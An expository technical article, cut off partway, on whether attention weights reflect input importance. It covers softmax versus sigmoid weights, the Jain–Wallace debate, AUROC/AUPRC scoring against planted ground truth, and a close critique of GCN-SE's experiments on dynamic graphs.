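# Testing whether attention weights track input importance with planted ground truth

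## Attention weights, importance and why the answer is planted

An attention weight is a number that a neural network computes for one part of its input and uses to scale that part before adding all the parts together. The parts can be words in a sentence, readings in a time series or people in a social network. Attention spread from machine translation in the mid-2010s to nearly every kind of data, and it is the central operation of the transformer, the design behind current language models. Because each weight belongs to one part of the input, the weights look like an explanation of the model's output. If a model calls a film review negative and you highlight the words with the largest weights, most readers will assume those words led the model to that answer. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, write that each weight is "a direct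 indication of how important each feature vector is" (a feature vector is the list of numbers that represents one part of the input).

Researchers have found it hard to check whether attention weights track input importance, because for most data nobody knows which inputs were important. One solution is to generate thousands of series with the predictive signal only in steps 3 and 7, so that the important inputs are known in advance. Researchers can then train a model on the series and see whether the weights at those steps stand out. Most experiments of this kind date from 2019 to 2024 and used models far smaller than today's.

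### Weights that compete and weights that don't

The network turns each part $i$ of the input into a vector $v_i$, which carries its content, and a score $s_i$, which measures how well that part fits what the network is computing at that point. It converts the scores into weights $a_i$ and outputs the sum

$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i .$$

So an attention weight is one factor in one term of a sum. Most networks do the conversion with the softmax function,

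$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

which makes every weight positive and makes them all sum to one. Take three inputs with scores 2, 1 and 0. Their softmax weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now raise the last score from 0 to 2. The weights become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, and the first input has lost more than a third of its weight although nothing about it changed. *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026), which compares attention functions in models of single-cell biology, calls this "a competitive mechanism".

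The alternative is a sigmoid gate, $a_i = 1/(1+e^{-s_i})$, which converts each score independently. The same three scores give 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, and raising the last score to 2 changes only the last value, to 0.88. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017), a paper on image recognition, uses the sigmoid so that a network can emphasise several of its channels (parallel sets of image features) at once.

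The choice between softmax and sigmoid affects how to compare weights with importance. Softmax weights sum to 1, so the weight at step 5 may fall only because the weight at step 7 rose. Four equally important steps with equal weights can have at most 0.25 each, so a rule that counts a step as important only if its weight is above 0.5 would miss all four. Sigmoid gates have no fixed sum, so all ten can be near 0.9. Their overall level carries little information because a later layer can rescale the weighted sum. It is therefore safer to compare the order of the weights within one trained model than their size.

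### A large weight on a short vector

Even ranking inputs by weight can mislead, because the weight is only one factor in the product $a_i v_i$. Suppose one input has weight 0.8 and a vector of length 1, and another has weight 0.2 and a vector of length 10. The first has four times the weight of the second, but it adds a vector of length 0.8 to the sum, while the second adds one of length 2.0.

Direction matters too. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, define the contribution of an input as its signed share of the output:

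$$c_i = a_i \cdot \frac{\lVert v_i \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert} \cdot \cos(o, v_i).$$

These shares sum to one. If the two vectors above point the same way, the output has length 2.8 and the shares are 29% and 71%. If the vectors are at right angles, the shares are 14% and 86%. If they point in opposite directions, the output shrinks to length 1.2 and the shares are −67% and 167%. The input with the 0.8 weight then has a negative share because its vector points in the opposite direction to the output.

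Trained models behave like this. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured attention weights and vector lengths in BERT, a language model from 2018. Earlier analysts had reported that BERT puts very large weights on the marker that separates two passages of text, even though the marker has no content. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's vectors tend to be shorter where its weights are larger (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two factors largely cancel and the marker contributes little.

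Current language models show the same pattern at the start of the text. Each layer of these models runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often takes the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models, while carrying hardly any information. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) examined five open-weight models and found that the first token's vector is 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical vector in the same head and points slightly against the others.

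Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested how much this damages the weights as a ranking. They deleted tokens' vectors inside four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, in the order given by several importance measures, and tracked how well the models still predicted text. Raw attention weights gave the worst order. Multiplying the weights by vector length improved it, and including direction improved it further. The main experiment left the heavily weighted but empty tokens out of the deletion, so those tokens can't be the whole reason raw weights did worst.

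### Planted importance and used importance

"Importance" also needs splitting before anyone can compare weights with it. *Planted importance* is the relevance of each input to the label, as fixed by whoever generates the data. It exists before any model does. *Used importance* is how much the output of one particular trained model depends on an input. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, draw the same line, between a ground truth about the process that generated the data and a ground truth about the model's behaviour. They measure the model's behaviour by intervention:

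$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output, $S_j$ is a part of the input, and $x \setminus S_j$ is the input without that part. If a classifier gives the right class a probability of 0.92 with the full input and 0.55 without step 7, the used importance of step 7 is 0.37.

Planted importance, used importance and the attention weight can all differ. If a generator writes the label equally clearly into steps 3 and 7, the two steps have equal planted importance. But a model needs only one of them and may have learned to rely on step 3 alone, so that the used importance of step 7 is zero. The attention weight at step 7 may still be large if the vector at that step is short.

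(Removal has a blind spot of its own in this example. If the model relies on both steps and either would be enough, then removing them one at a time changes almost nothing, and both look useless. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the same trouble with redundant attention heads.)

People who present attention weights as an explanation of a model are making a claim about used importance. A planted test compares the weights with planted importance, so it needs an argument that links the two. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, gives the usual argument, which is that an accurate model probably relies on the planted signal if that signal is the only thing in the data that separates the classes. This isn't certain, because an accurate model can still ignore some of the planted evidence.

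### Jain and Wallace, and the missing answer key

The best-known test of attention as explanation used real data. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models to classify film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug reactions and hospital discharge summaries, to answer questions, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text forwards and backwards and builds a hidden vector at every word. Attention then weights those vectors.

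They first compared the attention weights with two post-hoc attributions, which are importance scores computed after training. The gradient score is the rate at which the output changes with a word's input when the attention weights are held fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in the output when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A τ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a τ of 0 means no overall agreement.

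For the BiLSTM, the averages for each dataset and class ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 against gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 against leave-one-out. The gradient figure for the IMDB film reviews was 0.37. Ignoring ties, this means the two rankings put about 69% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

With a simpler encoder, which processes each word's vector separately, attention weights matched gradients much better, with averages from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM's hidden vectors cause the problem. A word's hidden vector may already contain information from every other word in the text before attention is applied, so the weight at a position isn't a weight on that word alone. The point applies to any model that mixes its inputs before weighting them, including every transformer with more than one layer.

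In a second set of experiments, they changed only the attention weights in the trained model. They shuffled each text's weights at random a hundred times. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while moving the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and an alternative set emphasized "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. Shuffling moved the output for that review by a median of 0.006. They found alternative weights within these limits in every dataset, often even where a single word had held a large weight.

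The clearest exception was the diabetes task, where shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot for diabetic patients' discharge summaries. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words in those summaries reveal the diagnosis. If so, the weights mattered most where their data came closest to having a planted signal.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their altered weights. A model's attention weights come from a component trained together with the rest of the model, and Jain and Wallace had replaced them, separately for each text, with numbers that no trained model had produced. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained models with all the weights frozen to be equal. On one set of news articles, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960, compared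 with a drop from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. If a model does as well without learned weights, it is unsurprising that shuffling them has little effect on its output, and this result counts only against the choice of dataset.

The debate has since extended to models that generate text. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24% in several small language models. Predictions from GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter LLaMA hardly changed. This is limited evidence that the weights don't drive behaviour, because they confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions away, while the null results are for distances of 40 to 90.

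None of these experiments could show whether the weights ranked the inputs correctly, because nobody had the correct ranking. A τ of 0.37 between weights and gradients shows that they disagree, but not which of them is wrong or whether both are. Jain and Wallace said they did not regard the gradient scores as ground truth, but they could point out that gradients and leave-one-out agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

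That defence depends on the model. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared five newer attribution methods on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a small transformer. On the BiLSTM, the methods agreed moderately with one another (a mean τ of 0.43) and poorly with attention (0.18). On DistilBERT, they agreed even less with one another (0.11) than with attention (0.17). Low agreement with methods that don't agree among themselves is hardly evidence against attention. Neely and colleagues concluded that rank correlation is not an objective test unless the true ranking is available.

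Asking people which inputs matter doesn't supply the true ranking either. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on heat maps for image classifiers, gives the example of bird species that appear only in front of trees. A person would outline the bird, but the model may be classifying by the trees. If so, a heat map that highlights the trees is correct, and scoring it against the person's outline would wrongly count it as an error.

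### The planted test in four steps

Planting supplies the key by construction. The procedure is much the same whatever the data:

1. Generate inputs in which some chosen parts carry the label and the rest don't, and keep a record of which parts those are. Baer's software does this for time series by adding a background $n$, such as random noise, to a class-specific pattern $f$ that is zero outside a short window, so that $x = n + f$. It stores the window as a mask of ones and zeros.
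2. Train the model, and check its accuracy on fresh data from the same generator. The weights of a model that performs at chance level explain nothing.
3. Read off the weight that the trained model gives to each part.
4. Score the match between the weights and the mask.

Most of the difficulty is in generating the data, because everything outside the chosen parts has to be equally uninformative. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* handles this for images by placing six kinds of geometric shape over busy backgrounds drawn from the same distribution. It is easy to break this condition by accident. For example, if one class of series has a tall bump and the other a low one, rescaling every series to the same variance shrinks the background noise more in the class with the tall bump. A model can then tell the classes apart by the noise alone, anywhere in the series.

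In a graph, the parts that can carry the label are less obvious than in a series or a sentence. A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs, such as people and their friendships. In a dynamic graph, the edges change between time steps, as when people make new friends, and sometimes the labels change too, as when people move to other cities. The graph at one time step is called a snapshot. A typical task is to predict each node's label at the last step (say, the city where the person lives now) from all the snapshots and the known labels of some nodes.

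A graph neural network updates the vector of each node from the vectors of its neighbours. In the common version, the graph convolutional network, each layer takes a weighted average over the node and its neighbours, multiplies the result by a learned matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function. With two layers, a node therefore also receives information from the neighbours of its neighbours. A researcher can plant importance in a dynamic graph by making the edges of some snapshots follow the labels closely and the edges of others follow them loosely or not at all. *GCN-SE* (Fan, Yao and Joe-Wong, 2021) did this for a model with one sigmoid gate per snapshot.

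### Scoring ten time steps

Suppose a series has ten time steps and the generator has put the signal into steps 2, 3, 6 and 9. Two training runs of the same model, from different random starting points, give the attention weights below. The numbers are invented, and both runs use the same ten values in a different order.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
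| Planted importance | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weights, run A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Weights, run B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen important step has a larger weight than a randomly chosen unimportant one. With four important and six unimportant steps, there are 24 pairs. In run A, step 7, which is unimportant, has a larger weight than all four important steps, and every other pair is in the right order, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. In run B, the three largest weights are all on important steps, but step 9, also important, has a smaller weight than four unimportant steps, so the AUROC is again 20/24. Random weights would score 0.5 on average.

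AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on where in the ranking the mistakes fall. The usual estimate ranks the steps from largest weight to smallest and averages the precision at each important step, where precision is the share of steps up to that point that are important. Run A gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, for an average of 0.68. Run B gives 1, 1, 1 and 4/8, for an average of 0.88. The unimportant step ranked first in run A lowers the average far more than the important step ranked eighth in run B.

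The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the weights and the row of ones and zeros is 0.57 in both runs. In each run, the important steps have a mean weight of 0.65 and the others 0.33. Correlation is the natural choice when the generator plants importance in degrees, with some steps twice as informative as others, because AUROC and AUPRC require every input to be labelled either important or unimportant. But correlation depends on the size of the weights as well as their order, so one extreme weight can dominate it.

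AUROC also avoids a weakness that Jain and Wallace admitted in their measure. Kendall's τ counts every pair of words, including pairs of irrelevant words, whose meaningless order adds noise. AUROC counts only pairs in which the answer key marks one word as important and the other as irrelevant.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that, contrary to a common belief, AUPRC is not always the better measure when the important inputs are rare. The choice depends on how people will use the weights. Someone who looks only at the single largest weight gets a wrong answer from run A and a right one from run B, even though the two runs have the same AUROC. Reporting both measures takes little extra work.

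AUPRC should also be reported with its own chance level. In a long series, random weights have an AUPRC roughly equal to the fraction of inputs that are important, so about 0.01 if one in a hundred is. With ten steps, four of them important, random orderings average 0.53, which makes run A's 0.68 less impressive. The AUROC of 0.83 isn't decisive either, because 12 of the 210 ways to place four important steps in a ranking of ten score at least that high, so a random ordering does so about 6% of the time. A single run on ten time steps therefore can't establish much, even if the model is good.

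## Changing the relevance of chosen time steps in a dynamic graph

Attention weights are better evidence of which time steps matter if they change to match when a researcher changes the importance of those steps. Fan and colleagues tried this in 2021 with GCN-SE, a model that predicts the label of each node in a dynamic graph and computes one attention weight per snapshot. They built simulated graphs, altered chosen snapshots in several ways, and compared the weights with what they knew about the alterations. Then they looked for the same agreement in real data, which had no planted ground truth.

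Other models for dynamic graphs already used attention, and their designers often presented the weights as an explanation, but Fan, Yao and Joe-Wong found that none of them had verified this. Yao and Joe-Wong had avoided attention a year earlier. In *Interpretable Clustering on Dynamic Graphs with Recurrent Graph Neural Networks* (2020), they warned that attention can misstate which features matter and built RNNGCN, a model that gives older snapshots less weight at a rate it learns from the data. RNNGCN later served as the main comparison for GCN-SE.

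### One weight per snapshot

GCN-SE treats snapshots the way an image network treats colour channels. It computes its output in five stages:

1. Two graph convolutional layers process each snapshot separately. The first computes $Z_t^{(1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A}_t Z_t^{(0)} W^{(1)})$, and the second does the same to $Z_t^{(1)}$ with another learned matrix, $W^{(2)}$. Here $\hat{A}_t$ is the table of edges at step $t$, with a link from every node to itself and with each entry scaled down according to how many edges its two nodes have. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. $Z_t^{(0)}$ holds the nodes' attributes, or just an identity number for each node if there are none.
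2. A pooling step reduces all the node vectors of a snapshot to one number, $c_t$. (In the image network that inspired the design, pooling means taking the average.)
3. A gate with two layers turns the list $c = (c_1, \dots, c_T)$ into the attention weights, $a = \phi(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 c))$, where $\phi$ is the sigmoid function. The middle layer has half as many units as there are time steps.
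4. The model adds up the node vectors across time, $\hat{Z} = \sum_t a_t \hat{Z}_t^{(2)}$. The vectors $\hat{Z}_t^{(2)}$ come from a second pass of the same snapshots through two convolutional layers.
5. A final layer turns each node's row of $\hat{Z}$ into a predicted label for the last time step.

GCN-SE is in one respect a better setting for attention than Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM, which mixed the words before weighting them. GCN-SE computes the vectors for step 3 only from that step's edges and attributes, so the weight at step 3 scales only information from step 3. It combines information from different time steps only in the gate and in the sum.

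All nodes also share the same weights, one per time step, so a run on a graph with ten steps produces ten weights, however many nodes there are. The gate is trained on only one graph. With ten steps, it has about a hundred adjustable parameters for producing ten outputs from a nearly constant input, so it can learn almost any list of weights. In practice, each weight is close to a free parameter that training raises or lowers. This makes GCN-SE a fairly direct test of whether training raises the weights of informative inputs, but the result may not carry over to models that compute new weights for every example.

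### The simulated graph

In the simulated data, every node starts with a random label. At each later step, it has a 5% chance of switching to another label, chosen at random. Two nodes form an edge with probability 10% if they have the same label and 0.5% if they don't. Each snapshot is therefore a stochastic block model, a random graph in which the chance of an edge depends only on the labels of its two nodes. The nodes have no attributes, so the edges are the only evidence about the missing labels.

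The paper doesn't give the number of nodes or classes in this graph, and both affect how well a node's edges predict its label. If the classes are equally large, 95% of a node's edges lead to its own class when there are two classes, but only 69% do when there are ten. With four classes, a node has about 3 edges per snapshot if the graph has 100 nodes, and about 144 if it has 5,000. One snapshot is therefore weak evidence about a label in the small graph, but may be all a model needs in the large one. The graph has at least four classes, because one of the manipulations singles out four. Yao and Joe-Wong describe their own simulated graph fully (200 nodes, 50 steps, edge probabilities of 2% and 0.1%). Its two probabilities have the same 20-to-1 ratio, but it can't be the same graph because it has only two classes.

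The paper also does not give GCN-SE's accuracy on the simulated graphs, or state whether the researchers trained a new model after each manipulation. The second omission matters more because the gate computes its weights from the pooled numbers. Altering a snapshot would therefore change the weights even in an already trained model, and that change would have nothing to do with learning which snapshots are useful. Fan and colleagues mostly refer to "learned" weights, which suggests that they retrained.

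In their six-page conference paper, Fan and colleagues report the results of all the manipulations only as plotted curves with a verbal description. They give no table of weights and no score such as an AUROC.

### Thinning out and scrambling snapshots

In the first manipulation, Fan and colleagues removed 10%, 20% and 50% of the edges at steps 3, 8 and 9. The attention weights at those steps fell below their values for the unaltered graph, and fell further as more edges were removed. A graded response like this is less likely to occur by chance than a single drop.

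But deletion changes two things at once. A thinned snapshot carries less information about the labels, and it also has fewer edges. If the weights followed the number of edges and ignored the labels altogether, the plot would look much the same. (The convolution roughly averages over a node's neighbours instead of adding them up, so fewer edges don't automatically mean smaller vectors. That weakens the alternative without excluding it.)

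Another manipulation separates the two explanations. Fan and colleagues gave every node a random label at step 5 and generated that step's edges from the random labels. In a second case they did this at steps 6, 7 and 8. A scrambled snapshot has about as many edges as any other, and its nodes still form distinct groups, but the groups don't match the labels the model has to predict. In both cases, the weights at the scrambled steps fell below average and below the weights that the same steps had in the unaltered graph. Edge counts can't explain these lower weights. This is the cleanest of the manipulations because it changes only the connection between the snapshot and the labels to be predicted.

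They had a practical use in mind for this result. In a network of scientific co-authors, for example, the pandemic may have led to unusual collaborations in 2021, and a low weight for that year would indicate that it is a poor guide to people's research fields.

### Making a few snapshots stand out

Fan and colleagues also ran the scrambling test in reverse, with random labels at every step except step 7. The attention weight at step 7 rose well above its value for the original graph, while the weights at the other steps stayed close to their original values.

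A scrambled snapshot has a planted importance of zero in both this test and the previous one. Its weight fell when the other snapshots were good, but stayed roughly the same as when it was informative if the others were scrambled too. So the weights in these plots seem to reflect how a snapshot compares with the others in the same graph, and their level doesn't measure absolute relevance. Because a sigmoid gate leaves that level free, someone who trained GCN-SE on an unfamiliar graph and got ten similar weights couldn't tell whether all ten snapshots were useful or none were.

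In the remaining test of this type, the labels stay fixed over time, so every step would be equally informative without manipulation. At steps 1, 4, 5 and 8, nodes in four chosen classes form edges within their class with probability 40% and between classes with probability 10%. Fan and colleagues plot the weights from several runs and their average. In both, the weights at these four steps are clearly larger than the rest.

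If the four chosen steps have the four largest weights, AUROC and AUPRC are both 1. With ten time steps, a random ordering would do this once in 210 tries, and repeated runs make chance an even less plausible explanation. The weights appear to pass this test, which is the closest the study comes to a planted test with binary ground truth.

It is less clear what passing this test shows. The chosen snapshots have far more edges than the others, so the objection about edge counts applies again, in the opposite direction. The ratio between the two edge probabilities is also only 4 to 1 at these steps, compared with 20 to 1 in the basic generator, so it isn't obvious how much extra information about the labels the manipulation adds. The scrambling tests don't have this problem, and it would be reasonable to rely on them more.

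### Labels that drift and jump

When labels change over time, old snapshots become poor evidence of current labels. For example, a node that changed class at step 6 formed its connections in steps 1 to 5 as a member of its old class. Fan and colleagues therefore expected the weights to rise towards the last step. The weights in their plot do rise, approximating the exponential decay that RNNGCN assumes.

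Nothing in GCN-SE's gate favours recent steps, so the rising weights must come from the data. RNNGCN has this shape built in, because it keeps a running average of the edge tables, $\hat{A}_t = (1-\lambda)\hat{A}_{t-1} + \lambda A_t$, and learns only the rate $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the last snapshot has a weight of 0.5, the one before it 0.25, then 0.125, and so on. At a 5% rate of change, a node has a 63% chance of keeping the same label through nine steps in a row, so the first snapshot is still fairly informative and its weight should not be near zero. The plot has no numerical target, so it can't show whether GCN-SE's weights rise at the right rate.

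In the next manipulation, nodes change labels with a probability of 80% at step 3 and 20% at every other step. In a second case, the probability is 80% at steps 3, 5 and 7 and 20% at the others. Each burst of change makes everything before it nearly useless, so only the last burst should make the attention weights jump. Fan and colleagues report such a jump at step 3 in the first case and at step 7 in the second.

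The second case is more informative. If the gate reacted to any unusual snapshot, the weights should also have jumped at steps 3 and 5. They apparently didn't, and that pattern is hard to explain except by the snapshots' relevance to the final labels.

The shape of the curve fits less well. Fan and colleagues call the weights "step-like" and expect the snapshots after the last burst to resemble the final one. But with a 20% chance of change at each remaining step, a node keeps its label for seven steps in a row only 21% of the time. Planted importance should therefore keep rising long after step 3, with most of the rise near the end. If the weights were really flat after the jump, they matched the timing of the burst but not the relative importance of the snapshots after it.

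### A repeating pattern

The last manipulation modifies Brain, a real dataset of twelve snapshots made from fMRI scans. Each node is a small cube of brain tissue, and two nodes have an edge if their activity was similar during the snapshot's period. Fan and colleagues made the snapshots repeat every three steps, with slight noise. The attention weights then also repeated every three steps, both in each run and when averaged across runs. Fan and colleagues suggest using the weights to detect cycles, for example in political activity on Twitter, which might follow the four-year rhythm of American presidential elections.

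This test gives the weakest evidence about importance, because the researchers planted a periodic pattern rather than differences in importance. If steps 1, 4, 7 and 10 contain almost the same snapshot, training pushes their weights in almost the same direction, so the weights will tend to repeat whether or not they reflect relevance. The result does show that the weights depend on a snapshot's content and not only on its position, whereas RNNGCN's weights can't depend on content.

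Which of the three repeating snapshots gets the smallest weight also varies between runs. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the different random samples of training and test nodes in each run. That may be right, but someone who trained the model once and used the weights to identify the least important phase of the cycle could get a different answer from another run.

### Masking and retraining on real data

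For real graphs there is no answer key, so Fan and colleagues constructed an importance score for each time step. They used four datasets: two co-authorship networks of computer scientists (DBLP-3 and DBLP-5, named after the number of research fields that serve as labels), a network of Reddit posts linked by shared keywords, and the original Brain data. The procedure goes like this:

1. Train GCN-SE several times and average the attention weights.
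2. Put those weights, frozen, into a different model, such as an ordinary graph convolutional network, where they scale the snapshots' feature maps in a weighted sum. Train that model and record its accuracy, $m$.
3. Set the weight of step $k$ to zero, train the model again, and record the new accuracy, $m_k$.
4. Define the importance of step $k$ as the loss, $I_k = m - m_k$, averaged over at least 20 runs.
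5. Compute the correlation between the weights and the importance scores across time steps.

They then applied the same procedure to RNNGCN's decaying weights. The p-values below, which are not from their paper, were calculated on the assumption that the coefficients are ordinary Pearson correlations. Each p-value is the chance of a correlation at least this far from zero, in either direction, if weights and importance were unrelated.

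| Dataset | Time steps | Correlation, GCN-SE weights | p-value | Correlation, decaying weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP-3 | 10 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| DBLP-5 | 10 | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| Reddit | 10 | 0.38 | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| Brain | 12 | 0.48 | 0.11 | −0.03 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that the attention weights indicate the importance of each snapshot and that the decaying weights don't. (They call the correlations for decaying weights slightly negative on all datasets. The one for DBLP-3 is slightly positive, and −0.26 isn't all that slight.)

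Only the DBLP-3 correlation is significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.63 with ten points and about 0.58 with twelve. Even the DBLP-3 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.25 to 0.94. The interval for DBLP-5 runs from about −0.32 to 0.82. The comparison with decaying weights is also uncertain. A standard test of the difference between 0.76 and 0.03, which treats the two correlations as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.07.

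However, all four results are positive, as predicted, and combining the four one-sided tests by Fisher's method gives a p-value of about 0.002. This value is somewhat too low, because neighbouring years in a co-authorship network resemble each other and both DBLP datasets come from the same bibliography. Still, chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the four results together.

### A correlation that the procedure helps to create

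The importance score depends on the weights it is supposed to check, so chance isn't the only alternative explanation. Setting a weight of 0.9 to zero removes more from the sum than setting a weight of 0.2 to zero. Because the other weights are frozen, retraining can't compensate by relying more on particular remaining snapshots.

A small calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose ten snapshots are equally informative, and each adds the same signal plus independent noise of the same strength. Relative to a single snapshot, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of the weighted sum is

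$$R = \frac{\left(\sum_t a_t\right)^2}{\sum_t a_t^2}.$$

Suppose every snapshot matters equally by design, but the ten weights are set arbitrarily, in equal steps from 0.3 to 0.9. Then $R$ is 9.08. Zeroing the smallest weight lowers it to 8.38, and zeroing a weight of 0.7 lowers it to 8.08. The loss is smaller again for the very largest weights (zeroing the 0.9 gives 8.24), because removing an input that had too much influence does less damage. Across the ten steps, the correlation between the weight and the loss in $R$ is still 0.52, higher than three of the four correlations in the table.

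The figure depends on how far apart the weights are. It is 0.19 for weights between 0.5 and 0.7, and 0.25 for weights that halve with each step back. This calculation shows that the baseline for the reported correlations should be some positive number, which nobody has measured, rather than zero. It doesn't show that the correlations are an artefact. Zeroing snapshots one at a time in a model with equal weights, and comparing the resulting losses with GCN-SE's weights, would have removed the problem.

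This makes the decaying weights look worse, since they scored around zero or below in a procedure that probably favors positive scores. But the labels in all four datasets tested stay fixed over time, so there was little reason for old snapshots to matter less. The decaying weights would have had their best chance of scoring well on a fifth dataset, DBLP-E, the only one in which authors move between fields. Fan and colleagues used it to compare accuracy but left it out of the masking test.

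$I_k$ roughly measures how hard a snapshot is to replace. It isn't planted importance, because nobody generated the data. It also isn't the used importance of GCN-SE, because the accuracy comes from a different model, which is retrained each time a snapshot is removed and can learn to rely on the snapshots that remain. If mostly the same people co-author papers in 2012 and 2013, removing either year lowers accuracy very little, even if the original GCN-SE relied heavily on one of them.

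The losses must also have been small compared with the noise. DBLP-5 has 6,606 nodes, of which 10% are for testing, so the sampling of test nodes alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points in one run and about 0.4 points in an average of 20 independent runs. GCN-SE with weights computed from the edges alone reached an accuracy of 0.6683 on DBLP-5, only 0.05 points above the 0.6678 of a plain graph convolutional network that adds up all the snapshots equally. When learned weights gain this little, the ranking of the time steps can't make much difference to the model's accuracy. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought that a test of attention was uninformative in this situation. Noise usually pulls a correlation towards zero, so the true figure for DBLP-5 could be higher than 0.39.

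Brain is the better test case, because there the same version of GCN-SE reached 0.47 and the plain network only 0.38. Reddit is the worst, because GCN-SE's accuracy there was 0.30 with four classes. The paper lists an AUC (another name for AUROC) of 0.22 for Reddit, far below chance, and an F1 score of 0.91 for Brain alongside an accuracy of 0.51. Those figures make sense only if the AUC and F1 tables were swapped, which looks likely. If so, GCN-SE's AUC on Reddit was 0.51, about chance, and the correlation of 0.38 describes the weights of a model that had learned almost nothing.

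So the real-data check is weaker evidence than it appears from its four positive numbers. Most of the evidence that GCN-SE's weights track importance comes from the simulated graphs, especially those with scrambled snapshots or repeated bursts of label change, because the obvious alternative explanations can't account for those results.

### Attention over snapshots since 2021

*A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) lists GCN-SE among the earlier explainers for dynamic graphs. *DyExplainer* (2023) cites GCN-SE and builds a model around sparse attention, which concentrates on a few inputs, to capture both structure and change over time.

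Some researchers now assume that attention weights show importance. In *Dual Spatial-Temporal Attribution*, Nekka, Seba and colleagues (2026) explain the alarms of AddGraph, a model that looks for suspicious edges in dynamic graphs. For recent history, they read AddGraph's attention weights directly, on the grounds that this is exactly faithful to the model's internal weighting. It is, but that doesn't make the weights a measure of how much the output depends on each snapshot. For older history, they use gradients. Changing the snapshot that the gradients pick out moves the model's score by 0.127 on average, against 0.074 for a snapshot picked at random, which supports the gradients but doesn't test the attention weights.

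The same group made fuller use of comparison with a random pick in a second paper, *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (Nekka, Seba and colleagues, 2026). They studied StrGNN, a detector that considers five snapshots at a time and has no attention over them. They zeroed the snapshot that each explanation method nominated, without retraining the detector, and divided the effect by the effect of zeroing a random snapshot. A useless method should score about 1, and random nominations, the measured baseline, scored 0.97. A simple gradient method scored 1.84 and their own method 1.60. A compute-heavy method that searches for the best explanation of each alarm separately scored 0.84, worse than random nomination. Because the detector stays frozen, this test measures used importance, which the masking test for GCN-SE did not.

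Planted tests have also become more demanding. In each of the simulated graphs for GCN-SE, the informative steps are the same for every node. *DGPExplainer* (2026) describes a synthetic dataset of 1,000 graph sequences, each built on a random network of ten nodes. The generator inserts three small patterns (a house, a wheel and a grid) into the network one after another, starting at a random time, and their order determines the class. The important steps therefore differ between sequences, so a model can't succeed by learning a fixed weight for each position. It also can't succeed by finding the single most informative snapshot, because every class contains the same three patterns.

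Nekka and colleagues found that StrGNN's published code rearranged its data incorrectly before the part of the network that handles time, so "step 3" contained a mixture of data from different snapshots. The code ran and the detector worked, but any importance score for step 3 would have referred to the wrong data. On real data, such an error can go unnoticed for years. In a test like the one with deleted edges at steps 3, 8 and 9, the weights would probably have dropped at the wrong steps, which would have exposed the error.

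## How much importance a change to the graph plants

Fan and colleagues expected a snapshot to become less informative about the labels when they deleted edges from it, and more informative when they raised its edge probabilities. These expectations can be checked in a stochastic block model, because the edge probabilities determine how much a snapshot reveals about the labels.

### A signal-to-noise ratio for one snapshot

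Take a graph with $n$ nodes in $k$ equally large classes. Two nodes form an edge with probability $p$ if they belong to the same class and with probability $q$ if they don't. The signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{n(p-q)^2}{k\,(p+(k-1)q)}.$$

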